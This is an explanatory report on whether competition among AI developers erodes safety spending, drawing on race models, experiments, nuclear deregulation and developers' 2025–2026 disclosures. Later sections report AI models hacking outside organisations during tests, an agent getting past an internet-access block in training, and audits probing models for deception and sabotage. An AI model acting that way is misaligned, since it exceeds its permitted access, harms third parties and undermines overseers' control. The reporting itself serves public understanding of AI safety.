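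Several other inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgement. Gan assumes the 5 percent share for safety, the growth in computing power, the discount rate and the size of the prize. The developers in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, and the common rule ignores losses to the public.

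In the model, more competitors make the race more dangerous, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude, but here each newcomer brings its own computing power. Two developers would use 11 percent of their computing power for research and face a 53 percent risk, while four would use 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. If every developer adds the same amount of danger, the share used for research can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five developers.

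### Whether rivals respond to restraint

The models disagree about what happens when one developer slows down by itself. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can credibly commit to safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model with three developers, if one slows down a little, the others slow down slightly when the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without winning it, and speed up when it is worth less. When one developer adopts the near-zero research share of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

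Gan's developers choose their pace only once. If developers can instead watch each other and react, self-interest may be enough to slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of development that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a constant rate g, more slowly than the firms can develop. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

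The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with the profit from faster growth. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms pace themselves, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) compared with racing. When the risk is below that amount, neither will pace itself permanently. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival. When the risk is above this higher amount, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its plans alone).

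Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth while they wait. Even when the risk is high, the leading firm prefers to keep racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because the wait for safety to catch up would be too long and dangerous.

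Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally can build a lead before its rival sees the model and reacts. At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay before new models become visible. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk it can survive any delay. This is almost the opposite of the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous. Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing race, firms can also use it to check that a rival is holding back and to respond if it isn't.

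In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes these remarks and models two firms that each decide when to stop for good. If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, competition cannot push the technology past a certain ceiling, because both know that if one stops there, the other will follow immediately. Stronger competition raises the ceiling. In one example, it rises from a technology level of about 1.0 when the firms always split the market equally to about 3.5 when market shares depend moderately on who is ahead.

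If news of a stop takes time to arrive, each firm wants the other to stop first, because the one that stops loses ground until its rival notices. If the news is slow enough, the firms can race until disaster strikes. They also race to disaster in every equilibrium when each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, even if both would have been willing to stop.

Developers also have a reason to let a rival go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Release reveals whether the system is safe, while private testing gives only an imperfect signal. If a firm releases an unsafe system, it causes a catastrophe and the firm pays for part of the harm. The first firm to release gains a larger market share, partly because user data improves its product. But because the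 two systems rest on similar technology, a firm that waits can learn something about the safety of its own system from its rival's release.

If private testing is perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release, and together they would earn more by waiting. Each may still release early to secure the larger market share, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If private testing is poor and the two systems are so similar that releasing one reveals whether both are safe, each firm would rather let its rival take the risk. One or both may then wait even though releasing both systems early would have maximised their joint profits. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from racing to waiting for each other, and eventually neither would release early with or without competition.

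Waiting counts as a distortion here because it lowers the firms' joint profits. But when a catastrophe would cause great harm to society, the public is usually better off if neither firm releases early. Similar technology also strengthens the temptation to race, because it makes both systems more likely to be safe if one is, and a first mover gains most when both are safe. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm, which would not be possible after a permanent loss of control.

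### Evidence from experiments and from science

An online experiment gives some evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired participants, who each played a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that advanced furthest won a prize of 100 experimental currency units.

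A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if they had chosen it in every round. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44 percent of them from South Africa.

The results supported neither of the predictions Domingos and Han registered in advance. The group facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as the group facing 60 percent, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The first result is surprising because the best strategy in the game is to start with Unsafe at 60 percent and with Safe at 90 percent, copying the opponent afterwards.

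The clearest pattern came from later, exploratory analysis. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead reduced unsafe choices in both versions of the full analysis, but the effect was statistically significant in only one, and narrowly (p = 0.048).

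The experiment also cannot show that competition lowers safety, because every participant had a rival and was offered the same prize. It had no comparison group that played alone or without a prize. Players' risky choices endangered only themselves, whereas AI developers can put others at risk. Domingos and Han warn that their results on the opponent's previous move do not establish cause and effect.

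Biologists who study the structure of proteins compete to publish first, with their careers at stake. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that takes longer to improve its work risks losing it. In *Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures with objective measures of quality. They estimated in advance how important each structure was likely to be. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

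The more important structures could have been of lower quality because they are harder to determine. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose scientists depended less on being first to publish. The link between importance and low quality was weaker among these groups, which suggests that the race was a cause. The case supports the claim that a prize for being first makes people hurry and lowers the quality of their work. It is weaker evidence about danger to others, because a poor protein structure mostly wastes later researchers' time and money, and they can determine the structure again.

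### Assumptions that decide the result

Competition lowers safety in these models only if safety and speed draw on the same resources. If better safety also makes a product perform better, developers face little trade-off. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable. Helping a weaker developer catch up can improve safety in such a market, but in a race with a strong trade-off it encourages all developers to neglect safety. Customers who pay for safety could similarly reverse the effect of competition.

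The advantage of being first also has to be large and private. In Gan's model, it disappears if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research still adds to a danger that it shares fully with the others, so they slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. Actual open-source releases are much less open than this, because developers keep some of their research private and publish the rest late. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use whatever the developers publish.

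Developers who are required to spend more on safety still have a reason to hurry. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing developers increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. He therefore expects the race to remain as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

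The more pessimistic results depend on developers being unable to see and respond to each other's moves. Armstrong's teams and Gan's developers choose once, so none can make its restraint conditional on a rival's. Fudenberg and Koh allow such responses. In their models, two firms that care only about profit can slow down without government intervention if the danger to their own profits is high enough and each can soon see what the other is building.

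## Competition for customers and staff and when it rewards safety

Customers may pay more for an AI model that fails less often, and employees who worry about the risks of AI may prefer to work for a careful developer. Both would lower c, the full cost of a safety dollar in the illustrative model. The effect on spending depends on which failures customers and staff know and care about. Most models of the race include the time that safety work takes but no revenue from customers who value it.

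### How firms that use AI compete on safety

In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several firms that sell similar products, such as travel agencies. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the AI model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, and may pay for more safety training on its own data. Finally, the firms decide how much to sell. The firms bear all the direct losses from accidents, such as fines and damage to their reputations, so the provider's only reason to invest in safety is that firms will pay more for a safer model.

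Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety training data grows. For each unit it sells, a firm has a cost of

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The number b measures the cost of imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own records. A firm adds data until another item would cost more than it brings in, which gives a target for the total k + n^ρ:

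k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of a data item, and A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its unit cost. If the provider's training falls short of the target, the firm makes up the difference. A regulator can raise the target by fining firms for accidents, which increases b. If β is 1, doubling b raises the target by 41 percent. However, strict rules may lead some firms not to use AI.

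Competition affects the target through A. A firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals, and it counts those customers as a gain even though the industry gains nothing from the switch. For example, in Tsoy's formulas with five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, 57 cents of every dollar that a firm gains by lowering its costs come from its rivals. Each firm therefore aims for 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit, which is still 3 percent less than would be best for the firms and their customers together. With eight or more such firms, competition would push the target above that amount too. The calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

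More competitors can mean less safety. In the same example, an increase from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by 17 percent, because each firm has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of safety. Similarly, Trout reports from general research on product safety that stronger competition reduces safety research when that research is a fixed cost firms pay in advance.

The provider may invest too little because it pays the full cost of its safety training but gets only part of the benefit. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as the firms, it gets half of what each firm gains from using the model. A fee per token, the unit of text a model processes, gives it only 43 percent in the example, because such a fee discourages firms from using the model. If ρ is 0.5 and the firms do some training of their own, a provider with a subscription fee collects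 only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains over its fee separately.

If the firms make up this shortfall themselves, their products are no less safe, but reaching the same target costs more. The shortfall can reduce safety when the provider does all the training, which may happen when it has many customers and one round of training benefits them all. Even then, fierce competition can make the firms willing to pay for more safety than would maximise their joint profit, so the provider may also invest beyond that level.

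Tsoy's main model leaves out catastrophes. It also has only one provider, so the competition is between firms that use AI. A provider with rivals might lose customers by neglecting safety, but it would probably also have less bargaining power, which in this model reduces its investment. The model further assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful. The result is therefore good evidence that business customers can create demand for reliability, but much weaker evidence about whether competition between developers increases their total safety spending.

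### Which failures customers pay to prevent

Customers can reward a careful developer only if they can tell that it is careful. A travel agency whose chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day will see a fault that occurs once in every 1,000 about ten times a day. The agency can then complain, compare suppliers and switch. Rare disasters give customers much less evidence. A developer with a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a rival with twice the annual risk still has an 82 percent chance.

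A developer may lose few customers even over frequent, visible failures if they harm only outsiders. Trout considers whether accidents harm customers or outsiders, together with how large and frequent they are. The table uses his examples.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A model gives faulty advice. Customers notice and can switch. | A model reproduces copyrighted text. Customers may notice but lose little. |
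| Large and rare | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a major technology platform. Customers would pay to prevent this but can hardly judge the risk. | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Customers cannot judge the risk and bear little of the harm. |

In the research that Trout reviews, firms tend to take less care when customers cannot see how safe a product is. Independent ratings can help. Car insurers in the United States, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, so buyers can compare cars without waiting for accidents. Similar ratings of AI models could help customers see the risk of large failures. They would protect outsiders less, because a buyer who knows how dangerous a model is to strangers may still choose it if it is cheaper or more capable.

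There is limited evidence on whether competition makes firms less careful about harming outsiders. Trout cites a study that found that firms invested more in pollution control in industries with fewer, larger firms, but later work contradicted that finding.

Some customers may prefer weaker safeguards. A safeguard that stops criminals from using a model to break into computers can also stop a security company from testing its clients' networks, and a military buyer may object to limits on what it can do with a model. A developer has a reason to weaken its safeguards if a competitor offers these customers the same capability with fewer restrictions.

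### Whether competition has improved alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has already made AI models safer because the pressure to release new models gave developers powerful incentives to build better tools for finding and correcting misaligned behaviour. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. An AI agent holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to make it deceive, flatter, commit sabotage or help with misuse. Another model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that developers can make a change, measure whether the score improves and repeat.

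According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 while models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He connects this with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes, with each correction adding to what they know for the next. On this view, a society that stops experimenting because the next step may be dangerous also loses the chance to learn how to manage the danger.

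The scores are evidence of better behaviour in tests, but Rinehart does not show that competition caused the improvement. Better research methods, public criticism or the developers' own concern could also have produced it. xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether", competes in the same market, so competition alone cannot explain why the other three improved. The scores also do not measure spending. A developer may improve a model's behaviour with a cheap automated test while spending less on safety than before.

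The improvement is still relevant to serious risks, because Petri tests for deception and sabotage as well as errors that annoy customers. However, an auditor can score only the behaviour it provokes, and a developer that repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score may produce one that does well mainly on that test. Rinehart leaves open whether the method can keep up with advances in capabilities and says that nothing guarantees the trend will continue in much more capable models. His argument is strongest for failures that developers can reproduce and correct many times. Wildavsky's method of learning from mistakes offers little protection against a disaster that a society could not survive or reverse.

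### Nuclear reactors after deregulation

The deregulation of American electricity markets shows how commercial pressure can affect safety in an industry with catastrophic risks. From the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies that sell power in competitive wholesale markets. Regulators had let the utilities base their prices on their costs, whereas the new owners received the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

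Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected both groups. The analysis also accounted for the plants' size and technology. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold.

In a later summary, Hausman reports that the sales were followed by fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator and lower radiation exposure among workers. The size of these effects is uncertain because unsafe events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt hours a year. Reactors that run more have more opportunities to malfunction,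 which makes the better safety record more notable.

Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive for owners. A running reactor produces electricity much more cheaply than a fossil fuel plant, so its owner loses a large profit each day it is idle. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt hour than it costs to run, a 30-day shutdown costs its owner $14.4m, in addition to repairs. A utility whose prices cover its costs loses less from a shutdown. The new owners therefore had a reason to improve maintenance, even though their customers did not choose electricity based on how safely it was produced.

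*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of earlier research on unplanned reactor shutdowns, and found that the sales had much smaller and less statistically significant effects. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was not statistically significant. The corrected results give little reason to believe that competition made reactors safer, but they also do not show that it made them more dangerous.

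The American experience may also be unusual. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended Davis and Wolfram's work to nuclear plants around the world and found that the effects of market reform varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Benson measured reliability, which is related to safety but can conflict with it when an owner is deciding whether to stop a profitable reactor for an inspection.

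Hausman gives several reasons not to generalise from the result. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so the study assumes that it rises and falls with smaller events. Because the law limits what owners pay after a catastrophe, they still have too little reason to prevent one. The proposed mechanism also relies on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could ignore a danger that didn't interrupt production. The owner of a plant that is about to close may also skip repairs because there are few future profits to protect. Studies cited by Trout similarly find that firms with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

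An AI developer would have a similar incentive if a safety incident stopped it from selling access to its models. The more profitable the model, the more each day offline would cost. But reactor owners were running existing plants, not competing to be first to build a more powerful one. The case is therefore better evidence of how carefully developers operate models already on sale than of how much time they spend testing new ones.

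### How customers respond to AI developers

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic sees a commercial reason for safety but not how much it spends on safety for that reason. The company also warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

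Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic wrote that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. A careful developer therefore pays the full cost of its own precautions but may share the benefit of a better public image with other developers. The research reviewed by Trout found that reputation can encourage firms to make safer products, but that this effect weakens as competition increases.

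Anthropic's revenue shows how quickly demand for a developer's models can change. The company took in $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7bn in the first quarter and $11.6bn in the second, so growth slowed from roughly 150 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. The blogger attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of the models, saying that users disliked several versions of Claude and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed.

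If this explanation is right, a developer whose models seem less useful than a rival's can lose a great deal of growth within months. Safety work can prevent such losses when it makes a model more reliable, but it can cause them when it delays a model or makes it refuse legitimate requests. The revenue figures don't measure how much customers would pay for safety itself, because the competing models differed in many other ways. To measure that, a researcher would have to offer buyers equally capable models that differed in safety and see how much more they paid for the safer one.

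Customers who leave after a scandal are responding to the developer's reputation, not to how much it spends on safety. The developer may win them back with a public apology or a new policy on paper. It has a commercial reason to spend more on testing only if it expects the testing to prevent further scandals or if customers can check that the testing was done.

Investors may be less willing than customers to pay for caution. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and the company will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Because a prospectus is meant to attract investors, this emphasis would make sense if Anthropic thought investors valued reliable products but not costly restraint. But this is one commentator's interpretation, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic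 spends on safety.

### What staff can demand

Staff can press for safety measures that customers won't pay for. Employees may care about harm to strangers, and they may know about skipped tests or ignored warnings that customers never hear about. A developer that neglects safety may have to pay staff more or lose them to a more careful rival, much as a town with poor schools loses families in Tiebout's model.

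Staff could have considerable bargaining power. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and revenue of $35bn over the previous 12 months, or $6.6m per employee. If a careless developer of the same size had to pay each employee $100,000 a year more than a careful one, the higher salaries would cost it $530m a year. It could spend up to that amount on safety without losing money, provided that this satisfied its staff. But $530m is only 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue and about three days' sales at the third-quarter rate. A hypothetical pay gap of this size would justify a good deal of research and testing, but not a delay that cost the developer a week of sales.

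Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic listed the possible loss of key staff among its risks. This confirms that the company depends on its employees, but they may leave for higher pay or more interesting work as well as over safety. Even a resignation in protest can embarrass the developer without increasing safety spending, because the developer may replace the person with someone less concerned about safety. The developer has a financial reason to spend more on safety only if it expects further departures and finds them expensive.

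Staff can also change employers without making the industry as a whole safer. If the researchers most worried about AI all move to one developer, the others lose the people most likely to object to a risky release. A disaster at one of those companies could still harm everyone, including the researchers who left. Their move helps most if it slows down a careless developer they left, or if their work at the new one produces safety methods that others adopt.

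Employees may have more influence if they can vote on company decisions as well as quit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company will create a special class of shares for employees other than its founders, with votes on certain limited matters but no right to profits. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its board. The founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so employees who wanted more safety spending would still depend largely on the founders' agreement.

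## What AI developers have spent on safety and how it changed under pressure

Anthropic has published the share of its AI research and development (R&D) computing power that went to safety, but only for one week. The share was about 6 percent from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposed three things that developers could measure for the public, including how they allocate computing power. For most other figures on safety spending, outsiders depend on accounts that combine safety with other costs, or on what staff have told reporters.

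### What the published figures count

News outlets disagree about what a second number in the post, 12 percent, measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety received 12 percent of the computing power used for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-driven work used 12 percent of all R&D computing power. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that safety received between 6 and 12 percent depending on the type of research, which fits the first reading. All three give 6 percent as the lower or overall figure for safety.

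Anthropic called its estimates conservative. It also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. The figure leaves out the cost of delay.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) used Anthropic's prospectus to estimate how the company divided its computing costs in the first half of 2026. The last line of the table roughly converts the 6 percent into money by applying it to the line above.

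| Use of computing power | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38bn | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64bn | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93bn | 66% |
| Part of the line above that went to safety, at 6 percent | $0.36bn | 4% |

On this estimate, computing power for safety cost Anthropic about 2 percent of its $16.3bn revenue in those six months. The estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the previous half year and that Anthropic's definition of R&D matches the category in the table, which includes the company's own everyday use of Claude. In Gan's model, a developer gives 5 percent of all its computing power to safety, or 9 percent of the part used for research. Anthropic's corresponding figures would be 4 and 6 percent, so Gan's assumption is about right but slightly high.

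Staff costs could change the total a great deal. Anthropic spent $1.71bn, including shares, on its roughly 5,300 employees in its latest reported quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. If a tenth of the employees worked on safety and cost as much as the average, they would add $171m a quarter, nearly as much as the estimated cost of computing power. The tenth is a made-up figure, and without the real share, even the order of magnitude of Anthropic's safety budget is uncertain.

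Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research and described the returns on the company's safety investments as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that it runs its computing power as one shared resource, and Tom's Hardware found no explanation of how the company divides it between training, research and customers. The division matters because computing made up $7.33bn of Anthropic's $12.65bn in operating expenses in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

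OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the press. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors report revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The cost figure combines safety with everything else the company does. For 2024, Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5bn on R&D, which covers training, research computing, salaries and data, and includes an unspecified amount for safety research.

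Anthropic suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, but acknowledged that the industry has no standard method. A company's result could change a lot depending on what it counts as safety work. If one developer counted training a model to refuse harmful requests as safety work and another counted it as product development, the first would report a higher share for the same work.

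Published papers are easier to count than safety spending, but they are a poor measure of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 percent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That estimate covers researchers everywhere, not just those at the leading developers, and those developers may keep some of their safety research private.

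### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the team with Jan Leike, who later moved to Anthropic. Because the promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, the promised share would fall to 2 percent if OpenAI's total grew tenfold over the four years.

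OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. Leike resigned and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These people also said OpenAI had never made clear how much the team should get each year.

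Leike's account is first-hand, but he was leaving after a disagreement with the company. Fortune's sources were anonymous. A record of the chips the team used would settle the matter, but only OpenAI could publish one.

Trout treats the end of the team as evidence that competing developers neglect research on catastrophic risks. He notes that it was OpenAI's only team devoted to the safety and control of future superhuman systems. OpenAI said that it would spread the work across its other research groups, so spending may have fallen by less than the team's whole budget. Even if spending fell, managers may have wanted the chips for products that competed with Google's, or doubted that the research would succeed. The case is better evidence that a public promise of safety spending can differ widely from what staff receive.

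### Testing and safety rules in 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic delayed a model for safety testing in February 2025 while under strong commercial pressure. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that shortly before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of the safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that people might be able to use it to make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61bn. He told the team to take the time it needed.

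After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful" because of market pressure. The episode is a clear example of a developer accepting a short delay to reduce harm. However, the account depends on Bloomberg's access to the company, and outsiders can't tell how often Anthropic decided the other way.

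Two months later the Financial Times reported the opposite change at OpenAI. Staff and outside testers told the newspaper they now had days to examine new models for dangerous capabilities, rather than the months they once had. Some blamed competition. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

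Both accounts could be partly true, because a computer can repeat in an hour a test that once took people a week. But faster testing helps only with dangers testers already know how to look for. People need time to experiment to discover new ones, and a deadline of a few days does not allow that. Trout cites similar press reports from 2024 and 2025, including one about companies that tested models only after releasing them. He regards the growing number of such stories as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks. The number may also be growing because journalists have become more interested in AI, and staff who are satisfied with the testing have less reason to call a reporter.

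In the same month, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The clause resembles the behaviour Konisky looked for in US states, which was relaxing enforcement when competitors were more lenient. It can be defended on grounds other than profit, because if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, the same protection on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than before. That argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's, or if several developers each use the others' lower standards to justify their own. The clause was public, but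 it only permitted OpenAI to lower safeguards and is not evidence that it did so.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels according to how dangerous they were. According to Infobae, the policy as it stood in 2025 required Anthropic to take a temporary measure, such as weakening a model or postponing its release, if it could not immediately put in place the safeguards for a more dangerous level. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

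Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It repeated the argument in June in *When AI builds itself*, a report on using AI to develop AI. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, the company warned that a slowdown by one developer could reduce overall safety if less cautious ones kept advancing. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

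The argument depends on how rivals react and how dangerous they are. In Gan's model, when one company holds back, the danger falls and its rivals slow down a little too. But Gan's developers all add danger at the same rate, whereas Anthropic assumes that its rivals are less careful, in which case a pause that gave them the lead could do harm. Anthropic also profits from continuing to develop models, so it had a reason to find the argument convincing. The new policy is strong evidence that the company wanted the freedom to keep up with its competitors, but much weaker evidence that keeping up makes the public safer.

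### The pauses and staff moves of 2026

Developers accepted much longer delays in the second half of 2026, after their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

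In response, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, Axios reported in August. It started that run on 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a block on internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

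At the end of September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The Los Angeles Times attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI has not released the model, but they have to rely on the company for the reason. The length of the delay is hard to measure because a developer can replace a shelved model with a newer one. Weeks later, in a review of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2.

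Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The article also describes tests in which four models had reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Suspending dangerous tests can make people safer, but it would also reduce the amount of safety testing as measured in hours or computing power, so a fall in that amount does not always mean a developer is taking less care.

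Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next major model by more than a month, according to the prospectus it published on 26 October. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic said it needed the time to better protect its intellectual property and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. These statements deserve more weight than a blog post because a company can be sued over false or misleading claims in a prospectus.

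On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

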